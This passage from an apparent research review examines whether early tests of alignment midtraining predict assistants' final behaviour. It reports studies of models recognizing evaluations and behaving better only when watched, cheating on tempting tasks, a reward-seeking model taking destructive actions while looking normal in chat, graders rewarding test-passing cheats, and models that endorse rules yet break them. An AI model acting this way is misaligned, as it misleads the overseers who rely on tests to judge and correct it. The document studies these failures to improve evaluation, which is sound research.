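This is a particular problem for document interventions, because the documents often describe the same situations that testers use. One of the aligned documents in OpenAI's midtraining experiment outlines a film in which an AI monitor reviews another AI's code and has to choose between deception and honesty. A model trained on thousands of such documents may behave better in a test because it recognizes the setting, but no better in ordinary work. OpenAI raises this possibility and recommends that later experiments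 control for it.

Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's score, however. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in long agent tasks and in similar decisions from real use. All six handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles less well in tests than in production. The gap was largest in the models that most often misunderstood the test's purpose. For example, a model may recognize a test but assume that the examiner wants it to follow instructions regardless of the consequences.

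In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised success rates substantially, while telling it an incorrect purpose lowered them.

A small experiment on two Claude models gave an apparently different result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt the model to cheat and added one line describing it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line hinted at what the test was for as well as telling the model it was being tested. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the difference between the models is real, a test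 that gave a fairly accurate picture of one model may not do so for the next.

Developers can check an intervention the same way, by running each candidate twice, once normally and once with an accurate statement of what the test measures. Suppose an untreated model misbehaves 40% of the time normally and 15% of the time with the statement, while the treated model's rates are 18% and 14%. The treated model's advantage shrinks from 22 points to 1 with the statement, so the documents may mainly have made it better at identifying the test's purpose. The result would not prove this, because two models with different motives can both score well once they are told what a test measures.

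Test recognition can also distort the retained effect. If reinforcement learning makes the treated model better at recognizing tests, the measured gap between the treated and untreated models may widen even though the treated model behaves no better in real use. A retained effect above 1 would then look as if reinforcement learning had amplified the intervention's effect.

Tests based on real use avoid part of this problem. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and simulates how a new model would behave in the same situations. The conversations are realistic, cover situations that nobody thought to test, and give the model fewer signs that it is being evaluated. A developer could use the method on candidate models after a short post-training run, but probably not on base models.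 The method also depends on past conversations, which may contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that many interventions target.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulated deployment as one source of evidence, alongside fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits in which testers look for misconduct. Fixed tests are the easiest of these to run for early comparisons, but OpenAI discusses whether models recognize these tests and whether the results hold outside them.

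Kutasov and colleagues found that a fixed test can also mislead when the training data resembles it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like their tests, using answers in which the assistant had resisted temptation. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%, and answers that also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. But training of this kind did not improve results on a separate automated audit. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the tests and better on the audit. A developer who writes midtraining documents with one test in mind should therefore keep a very different test for the final comparison.

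Evidence of this kind may soon have a formal role. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the guidelines include tracking metagaming and having another team member write a dissenting report. Any senior leader reviewing the case could stop the run.

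The alignment measures Bu lists concern the data and graders used in reinforcement learning, so the guidelines alone would not require testing the pretraining documents. A developer who wanted to rely on those documents in a safety case would need to repeat the tests as training continued, because how often the model misbehaves and how often it recognizes that it is being tested can both change during the run.

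## How much does the answer depend on the post-training data?

OpenAI and Anthropic rewarded different behaviour during reinforcement learning, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. Much smaller changes to post-training can also matter. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about rules for assigning work fairly in an invented shipping business. After fine-tuning, it followed those rules 53 percentage points more often than a control model. When they changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples, the difference was only 8 points, and asking the model ordinary questions did not reveal the change. An early test that is accurate for one post-training recipe can therefore be wrong for another.

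### Examples that fit more than one motive

Suppose the fine-tuning data shows an assistant turning down requests for discounts. A model could learn from this to follow company policy or to maximize revenue. Both motives lead to the same replies in these examples, so the data doesn't determine which one the model learns. The replies would differ only when a customer is entitled to a refund. One hope for midtraining is that the documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning will determine which motive it adopts.

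A rough calculation shows when this could work. Treat fine-tuning as weighing motive A against motive B. After n examples,

odds of A over B = prior odds × [p(x₁|A) / p(x₁|B)] × … × [p(xₙ|A) / p(xₙ|B)],

where p(x|A) is the probability that someone with motive A would give the answer in example x. If both motives lead to the same answer, the ratio is 1, so thousands of such examples leave the odds where midtraining put them. But suppose someone with motive A would give a certain answer 5% of the time and someone with motive B 95% of the time. One such example divides the odds by 19, and three divide them by almost 7,000. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but it suggests why a few conflicting examples might outweigh a large collection of documents.

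### Documents that explain the examples

The favourable case is *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. The method trains a model on documents that connect behaviours in the spec to the values behind them, then fine-tunes it on example answers. In one simple version, the example answers express a liking for cream cheese. One model's documents link this taste to affordability, and another model's link it to America. If the method works, the same example answers should make the first model favour affordability more generally and the second become more pro-American.

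The method also did well on a test of whether AI agents turn against the people they work for. Baines and colleagues quote the original misalignment rates, and their own measurements of the released models came within four points of each:

| Model | Before alignment fine-tuning | Fine-tuning alone | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

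The same fine-tuning data was far more effective in Qwen2.5 when the model had first been trained on the documents. In Qwen3, fine-tuning alone removed most of the misalignment, so the documents could reduce it only a little further.

The cheese experiment was harder to reproduce. Baines's team repeated it on six models, without access to all of the original data and scoring code. For each value, they calculated

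interaction = [T(documents, fine-tuning) − T(fine-tuning only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)],

where T is how strongly the model expresses the value. The first bracket is the documents' effect after the cheese fine-tuning, and the second is their effect without it. A test before fine-tuning measures only the second bracket, so the interaction is the part that such a test misses.

Six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo had the largest interaction for affordability (0.20) but almost none for America (0.01), while Llama had the largest for America (0.16) and none for affordability. In three of the models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese examples than with them. An early test would have captured nearly the whole effect in some cases and missed most of it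 in others, with no obvious way to tell in advance which models it would work for. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### One decision in the shipping business

For a cleaner test, Baines and colleagues invented a world called Dispatch, in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk could follow either of two rules. One is a written charter, under which the clerk first excludes any crew that lacks the skill or specialty for the voyage or has already completed three voyages that week. It then picks whichever remaining crew has made the fewest voyages that year, using a series of tie-breakers if needed. The charter never mentions cost. The other rule is to maximize profit, which means choosing the lowest quote, because the payment for each voyage is fixed.

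One of their examples is a voyage with three sailors, five days and a difficulty of 4. The daily rate applies to each sailor, so it counts 15 times. These are the quotes in coins:

| Crew | Skill | Fixed fee | Daily rate × 15 | Specialty supplement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 40 | 300 | 65 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 235 | 225 | 50 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 245 | 450 | 100 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 245 | 525 | 45 | 815 |
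| Aldren | 3 | 105 | 675 | 110 | 890 |

All five crews hold the required specialty and are below the weekly limit, but only Kest has enough skill, so Kest is the right choice under the charter. Kest is also the cheapest crew, so a model trained on this example could learn either to follow the charter or to choose the cheapest crew.

Suppose Kest's fixed fee were 230 coins instead of 40, which would raise the total to 595. The charter ignores cost, so it would still select Kest, but the profit rule would select Uvara at 510. In the actual tests, the crew chosen by the charter cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

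The largest model in the experiment was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters. One version trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, another trained on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a control trained on ordinary text. The first two made four passes over about 47.5 million tokens of documents, or 190 million in total, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. All three then had the same instruction tuning and learned the task from 8,192 example assignments.

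### What 164 examples changed

In the basic recipe, the two rules agreed in every example assignment. In two variants, the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with assignments in which the rules conflicted and the answer followed one of them. The table shows how often each model then followed the charter in new cases where the rules conflicted:

| Documents in midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour profit |
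|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| None | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| Profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

With purely ambiguous examples, the documents had a very large effect in both directions. With 2% of the examples favouring profit, the charter documents were worth only 8 points over the control. With 2% favouring the charter, they were worth 15, because the control learned most of the desired behaviour from those few examples. (In the bottom right cell, the model never followed the charter, but 38% of its answers were also unreadable.)

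Testing the models before any of these assignments would not have predicted the three outcomes. At that stage, the model trained with charter documents followed the charter in 33% of cases and the control in 16%. More than half of the control's answers were unreadable, so part of the difference may come from the charter model being better at giving a readable answer.

The paper gives inconsistent token counts for the 164 examples, with 45,000 in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix. Even the highest is less than a thousandth of the 190 million tokens of documents.

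Smaller models showed the same pattern. In Gemma 3 12B, the charter documents raised adherence to the charter by 43 points when the examples were ambiguous, but by only one point when 2% of the examples favoured profit. In Gemma 3 27B, the changes were 32 and −5 points. Adding more documents did not help much. A version of GLM-4.5-Air trained on a billion tokens about the charter still followed it only 17% of the time after the conflicting examples. The documents had no effect on Gemma 3 4B at any dose. As with the inoculation documents of O'Brien and colleagues, a trial on a small model could have led a developer to reject an intervention that works in a larger one.

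The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. After training on ambiguous examples, it kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, its preference for the charter's crew fell sharply as the price difference grew. A test at one price could therefore miss much of the change.

It would be too strong to conclude that 2% of bad data cancels any midtraining. The 164 examples demonstrated exactly the choice that the test measured, so the model may have learned a habit for this one task without changing its values elsewhere. The agent test from *Model Spec Midtraining* is less direct, because the fine-tuning data consists of questions and answers while the test puts the model to work as an agent. There, Baines and colleagues replaced part of the data with answers that contradicted the spec:

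| Answers contradicting the spec | Qwen2.5, fine-tuning alone | Qwen2.5, documents first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |

Misalignment rose steeply in both models, but the documents' advantage shrank only from 38 points to 34. A developer comparing the two would still have chosen the better model, but would have badly underestimated how often it would misbehave. At 20%, the version with documents reached 67%, the same rate as before any alignment fine-tuning. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only at 80%.

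Li, Wichers and colleagues reported that the documents made models more robust to contradictory examples. But in the relevant figure, the model with documents started at a misalignment rate of about 50%, so it had little room to get worse. In another figure in the same paper, the rate for that condition is 5%, close to what Baines's team measured.

### The same answers in conversation

For early evaluation, the most important result comes from two of the models that trained on charter documents. One had seen only ambiguous examples and followed the charter 90% of the time. The other had seen 2% favouring profit and followed it 13% of the time. Baines and colleagues gave both of them four kinds of chat test:

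- a multiple-choice quiz on the charter, with 14 questions on each of its seven rules for choosing a crew;
- open questions about how they would pick a crew, scored by how many of the rules they mentioned;
- questions from other settings, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the invented rules turned up there;
- everyday dilemmas between following a rule and saving money, such as whether to honour a fairness policy when another supplier is cheaper.

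The two models scored almost the same on all four. They knew the charter equally well and claimed to favour rules over profit about equally often. A developer could not have told from these conversations which model chose the cheapest crew in 82% of the conflicting cases.

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they express when asked general questions with the decisions they make in concrete situations. In Dispatch, the conflicting examples changed revealed preferences but had almost no effect on stated ones.

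This also limits the use of a knowledge quiz as an early measure. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of Claude's constitution tended to behave better, but they compared models trained on different documents. Here only the fine-tuning differed, so a quiz about the documents was unlikely to detect the change.

Gemma 3 27B had knowledge of the charter but did not reliably use it to make decisions. Telling it to act as an AI dispatcher or to follow the charter by name made no significant difference. Only a prompt that listed the charter's rules in full clearly increased charter-following.

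Baines and colleagues compare this with a version of Claude Opus that researchers at Anthropic had deliberately trained to seek rewards. The model took destructive actions to get them, but it looked no different from an ordinary version in chat tests.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Post-training can't demonstrate every behaviour a developer wants, so much of the case for midtraining rests on how the model behaves in situations that post-training doesn't cover. In the example assignments, the answer never depended on two of the seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit and a tie-breaker that favours crews with more deferred voyages. Every example used for this test followed the charter and conflicted with profit.

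Both the control and the model with charter documents learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so a developer who tested only those rules would have seen no benefit from the documents. On the two undemonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air succeeded 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, while Gemma 3 27B succeeded 37% and 26% of the time. The documents helped, at least in the larger model, but that model still broke the undemonstrated rules in nearly half the cases.

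Part of the benefit came from demonstrations in the documents, about half of which worked through a specific case. When the team replaced the worked cases for those two rules with general descriptions, the improvement shrank in both models. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B, they removed the worked cases for every rule, then fine-tuned on ambiguous examples. The model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% without any documents.

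The team also invented a programming language, Python 4, whose rules include ending every line with two semicolons and writing AND in capitals. Models read documents about all the rules, then saw 256 or 1,024 fine-tuning examples, mostly programs that used only four of them. The table shows how often the models used each group of rules when a task called for them:

| Model | Demonstrated rules: 0 / 256 / 1,024 examples | Other rules: 0 / 256 / 1,024 examples |
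|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% / 81% / 83% | 48% / 25% / 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% / 91% / 88% | 60% / 59% / 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% / 90% / 91% | 75% / 68% / 50% |

The examples taught the models the demonstrated rules, but the models used the other rules less as fine-tuning went on. This decline surprised Baines and colleagues, since none of the examples contradicted those rules. Control models almost never used them, so the retained effect after 1,024 examples is about 0.20, 0.41 and 0.67 from the smallest model to the largest. A developer who tested before the coding examples would have greatly overestimated how much of the language the smaller models would keep using.

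The rules had to be checked directly because the models could solve problems without using them. After midtraining and fine-tuning, the models solved more problems, including ones whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules. In almost all cases, they solved these with a workaround, such as multiplying two matrices with nested lists instead of the language's own operator.

### Rewards in place of examples

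The result also changed when the team kept the ambiguous assignments but replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using grafts of Gemma 4 26B. The paper's text reports that the charter documents had a benefit of 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but its full results table shows 40% for the treated graft and 20% for the control, a difference of 20 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the benefit was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

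The rewards did not favour profit, because both rules gave the same correct answer. The training method alone apparently changed which rule the model used. A developer who used the supervised run as a forecast would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of 2.5 to 4. The grafts had also trained on different amounts of text (190 million tokens of charter documents versus 50 million for the control), which makes the exact effect sizes less reliable.

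When the models reasoned before answering, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage even without this training, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced that advantage. In its reasoning, the treated model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest. OpenAI's midtrained models also kept their advantage on questions resembling the documents but did not act better in agent tasks.

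Reinforcement learning does not always weaken what the documents taught. In Python 4, a graft of Gemma 4 31B used the undemonstrated rules more often as training progressed, though its use of them levelled off at around 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

All the Dispatch and Python 4 experiments are much simpler than real post-training. They use fictional rules, mostly have one training run per condition, and use a tenth of the tokens in the full Olmo 3 pipeline for instruction tuning. Baines and colleagues based their methods on published work and expect that frontier developers have better ones. The experiments are good evidence that a small change in the recipe can overturn an early result, but they can't show how often that happens with a commercial recipe.

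### Effects that depend on later training

Conflicting data made the documents look less useful, but documents with no visible effect can also turn out to matter after one particular kind of fine-tuning. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two traits. One character was an alien who studied quantum computing to conquer humanity. Another explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having human friends.

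After training on the documents alone, the models never expressed the trait of interest. The team then fine-tuned them on 1,000 answers showing only the other trait, such as an interest in quantum mechanics. The models then also said they aimed to subjugate humanity. Across three characters and two models, the trait of interest appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Models that had not been trained on the documents showed no such change after the same fine-tuning.

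The result depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. In Qwen3.5 9B, the untrained trait appeared in 49% to 93% of answers after fine-tuning on the matching data, but in at most 10% after fine-tuning on similar data, such as data about an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics. A standardized run using chemistry would have passed documents that a run using quantum mechanics would have failed. For one of the three characters, the instructions for writing the documents explicitly ruled out the untrained trait in anyone who lacked the other trait, so the documents may have taught part of this selectivity. Each rate comes from only ten questions, with ten answers to each.

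Developers can't fine-tune on every possible topic, but Hahm and colleagues found a check that doesn't require fine-tuning. When they used a system prompt to ask for the first trait, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, compared with none in a model that had not been trained on the documents. A developer could try many such prompts on each candidate and save fine-tuning for those that give worrying results.

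Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also wear an effect away. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. One version trained on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals. The scores come from 26 questions about animal welfare, which an AI judge graded:

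| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's comparison, a 36-point lead fell to 6 points and then to almost nothing. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, had found that most of the effect of their aligned documents survived a much longer post-training run. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned. If they are right, this is another reason to distrust tests that add documents to a finished assistant.

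The comparison has other weaknesses. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the initial lead is weak evidence about which format works better. The second model also improved by ten points between 2,500 and 5,000 unrelated examples, so scores evidently depend on general skill at answering questions as well as compassion. In a related experiment, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not.

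### What a fixed recipe should vary

Using one standardized post-training run makes the result depend on one recipe. Developers can avoid this and still compare candidates fairly by running each one through the same small set of recipes. In Dispatch, teaching the task took between 2 and 10 million tokens, compared with about 380 million for midtraining with 190 million tokens of documents, so a few extra versions would add little training compute.

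The most useful addition is a small share of conflicting examples, perhaps 2% in one version and 20% in another. Real post-training data contains such examples by accident, for instance when a grader rewards a program that passes its tests by cheating. In a hypothetical case, document set P leads to good choices 85% of the time when the data is all ambiguous, but only 15% of the time when 2% of it conflicts. For set Q, the rates are 70% and 40%. A developer who tested only with ambiguous data would pick P, but one who can't guarantee clean data should probably prefer Q.

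A version in which 2% of examples favour the desired behaviour is also worth including. If the control catches up, as it nearly did in Dispatch, a few good demonstrations may achieve most of what the documents do. The recipe should also leave some desired behaviours out of the examples, and one version should continue training on several thousand unrelated examples.

The tests then need situations where the desired motive and the most likely alternative lead to different actions. The prompts need to be ones that did not appear in training, and they need to vary in how much the model must give up to do the right thing. Questions about the model's values can stay in the test set but need their own score, because averaging them with the behavioral results could hide the fact that a model endorses a rule but breaks it.

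Such situations are easy to get wrong. In the first version of Dispatch, the charter did not settle every decision, and when it didn't, models chose the cheapest of the remaining crews. Baines and colleagues could not fully separate the two motives until they rewrote the rules so that the charter always gave exactly one answer.

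## How often does an early measure pick the better model?

In the study by Tice and colleagues, the base scores put four of the six pairs of models in the right order (67%), but a random ordering of the four models would do at least as well 37.5% of the time (9 of the 24 possible orders). No known safety study has enough independently pretrained models to estimate the success rate properly. The large statistical studies all concern capabilities, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

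In those studies, a good early measure picked the better of two models about 70% to 80% of the time, and a badly chosen one did worse than guessing. The success rate depended a lot on how different the two models really were.

### Fifty variants of one model

*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the choice a developer faces. The researchers continued training a one-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, each for 100 billion tokens. The variants differed in training objective, learning rate, data mix, document length and whether each document began with a label naming its source. The researchers then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory.

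Fifty variants make 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether an early measure favoured the variant that did better after fine-tuning. One measure was perplexity, which expresses the loss on held-out text on a different scale (lower is better). Another was a fill-in version, which scores how well a model restores short stretches deleted from a text. The rest were few-shot tests, which put one or more solved examples in the prompt. The table gives their pairwise accuracy:

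| Early measure | Commonsense | Retrieved document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Fill-in perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot, retrieved document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

The few-shot test with a retrieved document was the best or nearly the best predictor for all three tasks. An early test on the same task as the final one was often much worse. For example, few-shot questions from memory predicted the fine-tuned models' answers from memory slightly worse than a coin toss.

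Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine all five measures. They trained it on 30 of the variants, used it to predict the order of the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Its accuracy averaged 75%, 73% and 75% on the three tasks, compared with 69%, 72% and 68% for the best few-shot measure on the same splits. This is a modest gain for a method that requires fine-tuning 30 variants first.

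Accuracy rose steadily with the true difference between two models. The classifier and the best few-shot measure picked the better model about half the time among the fifth of pairs that were closest after fine-tuning, and about 90% of the time among the fifth that were furthest apart. An average of 75% is therefore a poor guide to any particular comparison. Because accuracy is so low for close pairs, early measures are better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to choosing the best model. The classifier's top seven or eight candidates always included the one that turned out best.

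### Why perplexity did worse than guessing

If perplexity had no predictive value, its pairwise accuracy across 50 unrelated models would fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The 50 variants were related, so this range is approximate, but the observed 33% to 38% is probably too low to be due to chance.

The training objective explains part of the mismatch between perplexity and performance after fine-tuning. Perplexity measures next-token prediction, and only 15 of the 50 variants trained purely on that. The others trained on filling in deleted text, continuing a given opening, or some mixture of these objectives. The variant with the worst perplexity scored badly because it had trained only on filling in deleted text and lacked practice at next-token prediction. The fine-tuned model did not particularly need that skill, and it tied for the best commonsense score.

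But the same pattern appears among variants with the same objective. Five of the pure next-token variants differed only in learning rate. As the rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, perplexity got worse with each increase, while the commonsense score after fine-tuning went from 69.8 to 70.9. In the group that combined next-token prediction with filling in, perplexity again got worse at every step, and the commonsense score rose from 70.4 to 73.4.

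The choice of test text mattered too. The team measured perplexity on the Pile, which includes code and scientific papers as well as web pages. Among the variants that learned to continue an opening, one trained only on web pages had worse perplexity than one trained on the full mix but scored higher on commonsense, 72.4 against 70.4.

Picking the model with higher perplexity would have been right 62% to 67% of the time here, but only because of how these 50 variants happened to differ. When models differ in size, lower perplexity usually goes with better results after fine-tuning, so this result is not a reason to prefer high perplexity in general. A safety score could fail in the same way if the candidates differ in something that affects the score but not the finished assistant, such as familiarity with multiple-choice questions.

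### Better scores that led to worse models

Longer pretraining can improve a base model but make the resulting assistant worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were instruction-tuned, however, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

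The team's explanation is that longer training makes a model's weights more sensitive to change. In small models, adding a fixed amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At some point the extra damage outweighs the improvement in the base model. The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may matter less for larger models or begin later in their training.

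The learning rate schedule can also reverse a ranking. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this improves the base model. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared this practice with keeping the rate constant after a short warm-up. These are the constant schedule's average scores relative to the best result from any schedule that lowered the rate:

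| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |

The team tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each model, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the reversal. They found that lowering the learning rate during pretraining leaves a model in a sharper minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. This resembles the explanation for overtraining, in that a base score measures how good the weights are now but not how well they will tolerate further training.

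Pairwise accuracy can also vary widely within one study, as in the full results for the 8-billion-parameter models. Without midtraining, the base scores ordered 9 of 20 pairs of schedules correctly, excluding one tie. With midtraining, the differences between schedules were much larger, and the base scores ordered 24 of 28 pairs correctly. But the schedule with the best base score in the midtraining comparison came fourth after fine-tuning, 2.5 points behind the constant schedule.

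Measuring after supervised fine-tuning can also pick the wrong model, because reinforcement learning can change the ranking again. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used over a million GPU-hours to train models on mathematics problems, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Fine-tuning on the same examples many times, or only on short ones, often raised the score after fine-tuning more than the final score.

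A different score predicted the outcome much better. Instead of measuring how often a model solves a problem on one attempt, the team measured how often it succeeds at least once in 64 attempts. If c of n recorded answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model with 4 correct answers out of 256 has a success rate of 1.6% on one attempt but 69% on 64. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer that the model sometimes produces, so the second figure is closer to what this stage has to work with. Its rank correlation with the final results was 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for the ordinary score.

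The same idea might help with safety. Suppose two candidate models each misbehave in 1% of answers, but the first does so occasionally on many prompts and the second only on a few. If a flawed grader rewards the misbehaviour, reinforcement learning has many more chances to reinforce it in the first model. A developer could measure the share of prompts on which a candidate misbehaves at least once in 64 answers. Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics, so we don't know whether this measure would predict misconduct as well as it predicts correct answers.

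### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers also save compute by testing data on a small model and assuming that the results hold for a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They pretrained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. In about 80% of pairs, the recipe that ranked higher at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion, and the smaller models used roughly 2% of the compute. Eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes did no better for the same compute.

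The success rate varied greatly between tests. The team could predict results on easy science questions from tiny models, but results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were nearly unpredictable until the end. Predictions were good only on tests where random seeds made little difference or the recipes' scores differed widely. Scoring the probability of the correct answer, as the Olmo team does, often helped. On two coding benchmarks that were too hard for small models, it raised prediction accuracy from near chance to about 80%. A safety tester could likewise record the probability a model gives the misaligned option in a forced choice, not just which option it picks.

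These figures assume that the large model will use standard settings for its size, whatever the data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that in practice developers tune the settings to their chosen data. The researchers compared 23 data recipes and tuned the larger models, of up to 1 billion parameters, separately for each recipe. When small models were trained at standard learning rates, their ranking of the recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the larger models' ranking. In one case, a slightly higher learning rate changed which of two datasets looked better.

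Their remedy is to train the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which raised the correlation above 0.92. A simplified calculation for a single training step shows why this can help. With learning rate η, the change in the loss on test text is roughly

−ηa + ½η²b,

where a measures how well the training data's update matches what the test text calls for, and b measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose dataset 1 has a = 3 and b = 4, and dataset 2 has a = 2 and b = 1. At η = 0.1 the changes are −0.28 and −0.195, so dataset 1 wins. At η = 1 they are −1 and −1.5, so dataset 2 wins. A very low rate makes the second term negligible and leaves the match between the data and the test.

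This remedy may not work well for safety research. A small model trained so gently learns little, so a disposition that depends on a few hundred million tokens of synthetic documents might not show up at all. Several interventions described earlier, including the inoculation documents and the shipping charter, worked at one model size and failed at another.

Both studies also compared small base models with large base models. A developer who tests a small base model to forecast a large assistant is making two predictions at once. If each orders 80% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, the combined forecast is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. (The second term covers pairs where the two errors cancel out.)

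### How large a gap has to be

Some wrong predictions come from treating noise as a difference. Take a test with 1,500 two-option questions, about as many as Tice and colleagues drew from their textbook, and two models that choose the misaligned option 42% and 38% of the time. The standard error of one rate near 40% is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,500) = 1.26 percentage points,

and that of the difference between two is √2 times as large, or 1.79 points. The 4-point gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, which many researchers would accept as a real difference. But the calculation leaves out the variation between training seeds.

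*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied variation between seeds by pretraining models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but answers to individual questions varied. Agreement between two seeds was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical answers. In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the loss suddenly spiked during training and accuracy dropped. If a fifth of all runs went wrong like this, a comparison of two single runs would include at least one bad run 36% of the time. A developer can at least check the training loss for such spikes.

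Magnusson and colleagues provide a figure in percentage points. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some recipes on most tasks. If σ is this standard deviation, the standard error of the gap between two single runs becomes √(1.79² + 2σ²):

| Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error of the gap | A 4-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
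| 0 points | 1.8 points | 2.2 |
| 1 point | 2.3 points | 1.8 |
| 2 points | 3.3 points | 1.2 |

If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the 4-point gap could easily be chance. Asking more questions would barely help, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.8 points. Using more seeds would help more. A developer would need about three runs of each candidate to bring the gap back to two standard errors if the standard deviation is 1 point, and about ten if it is 2. These numbers are slightly too high, because part of the variation between seeds is the same randomness in individual answers that the first calculation already includes.

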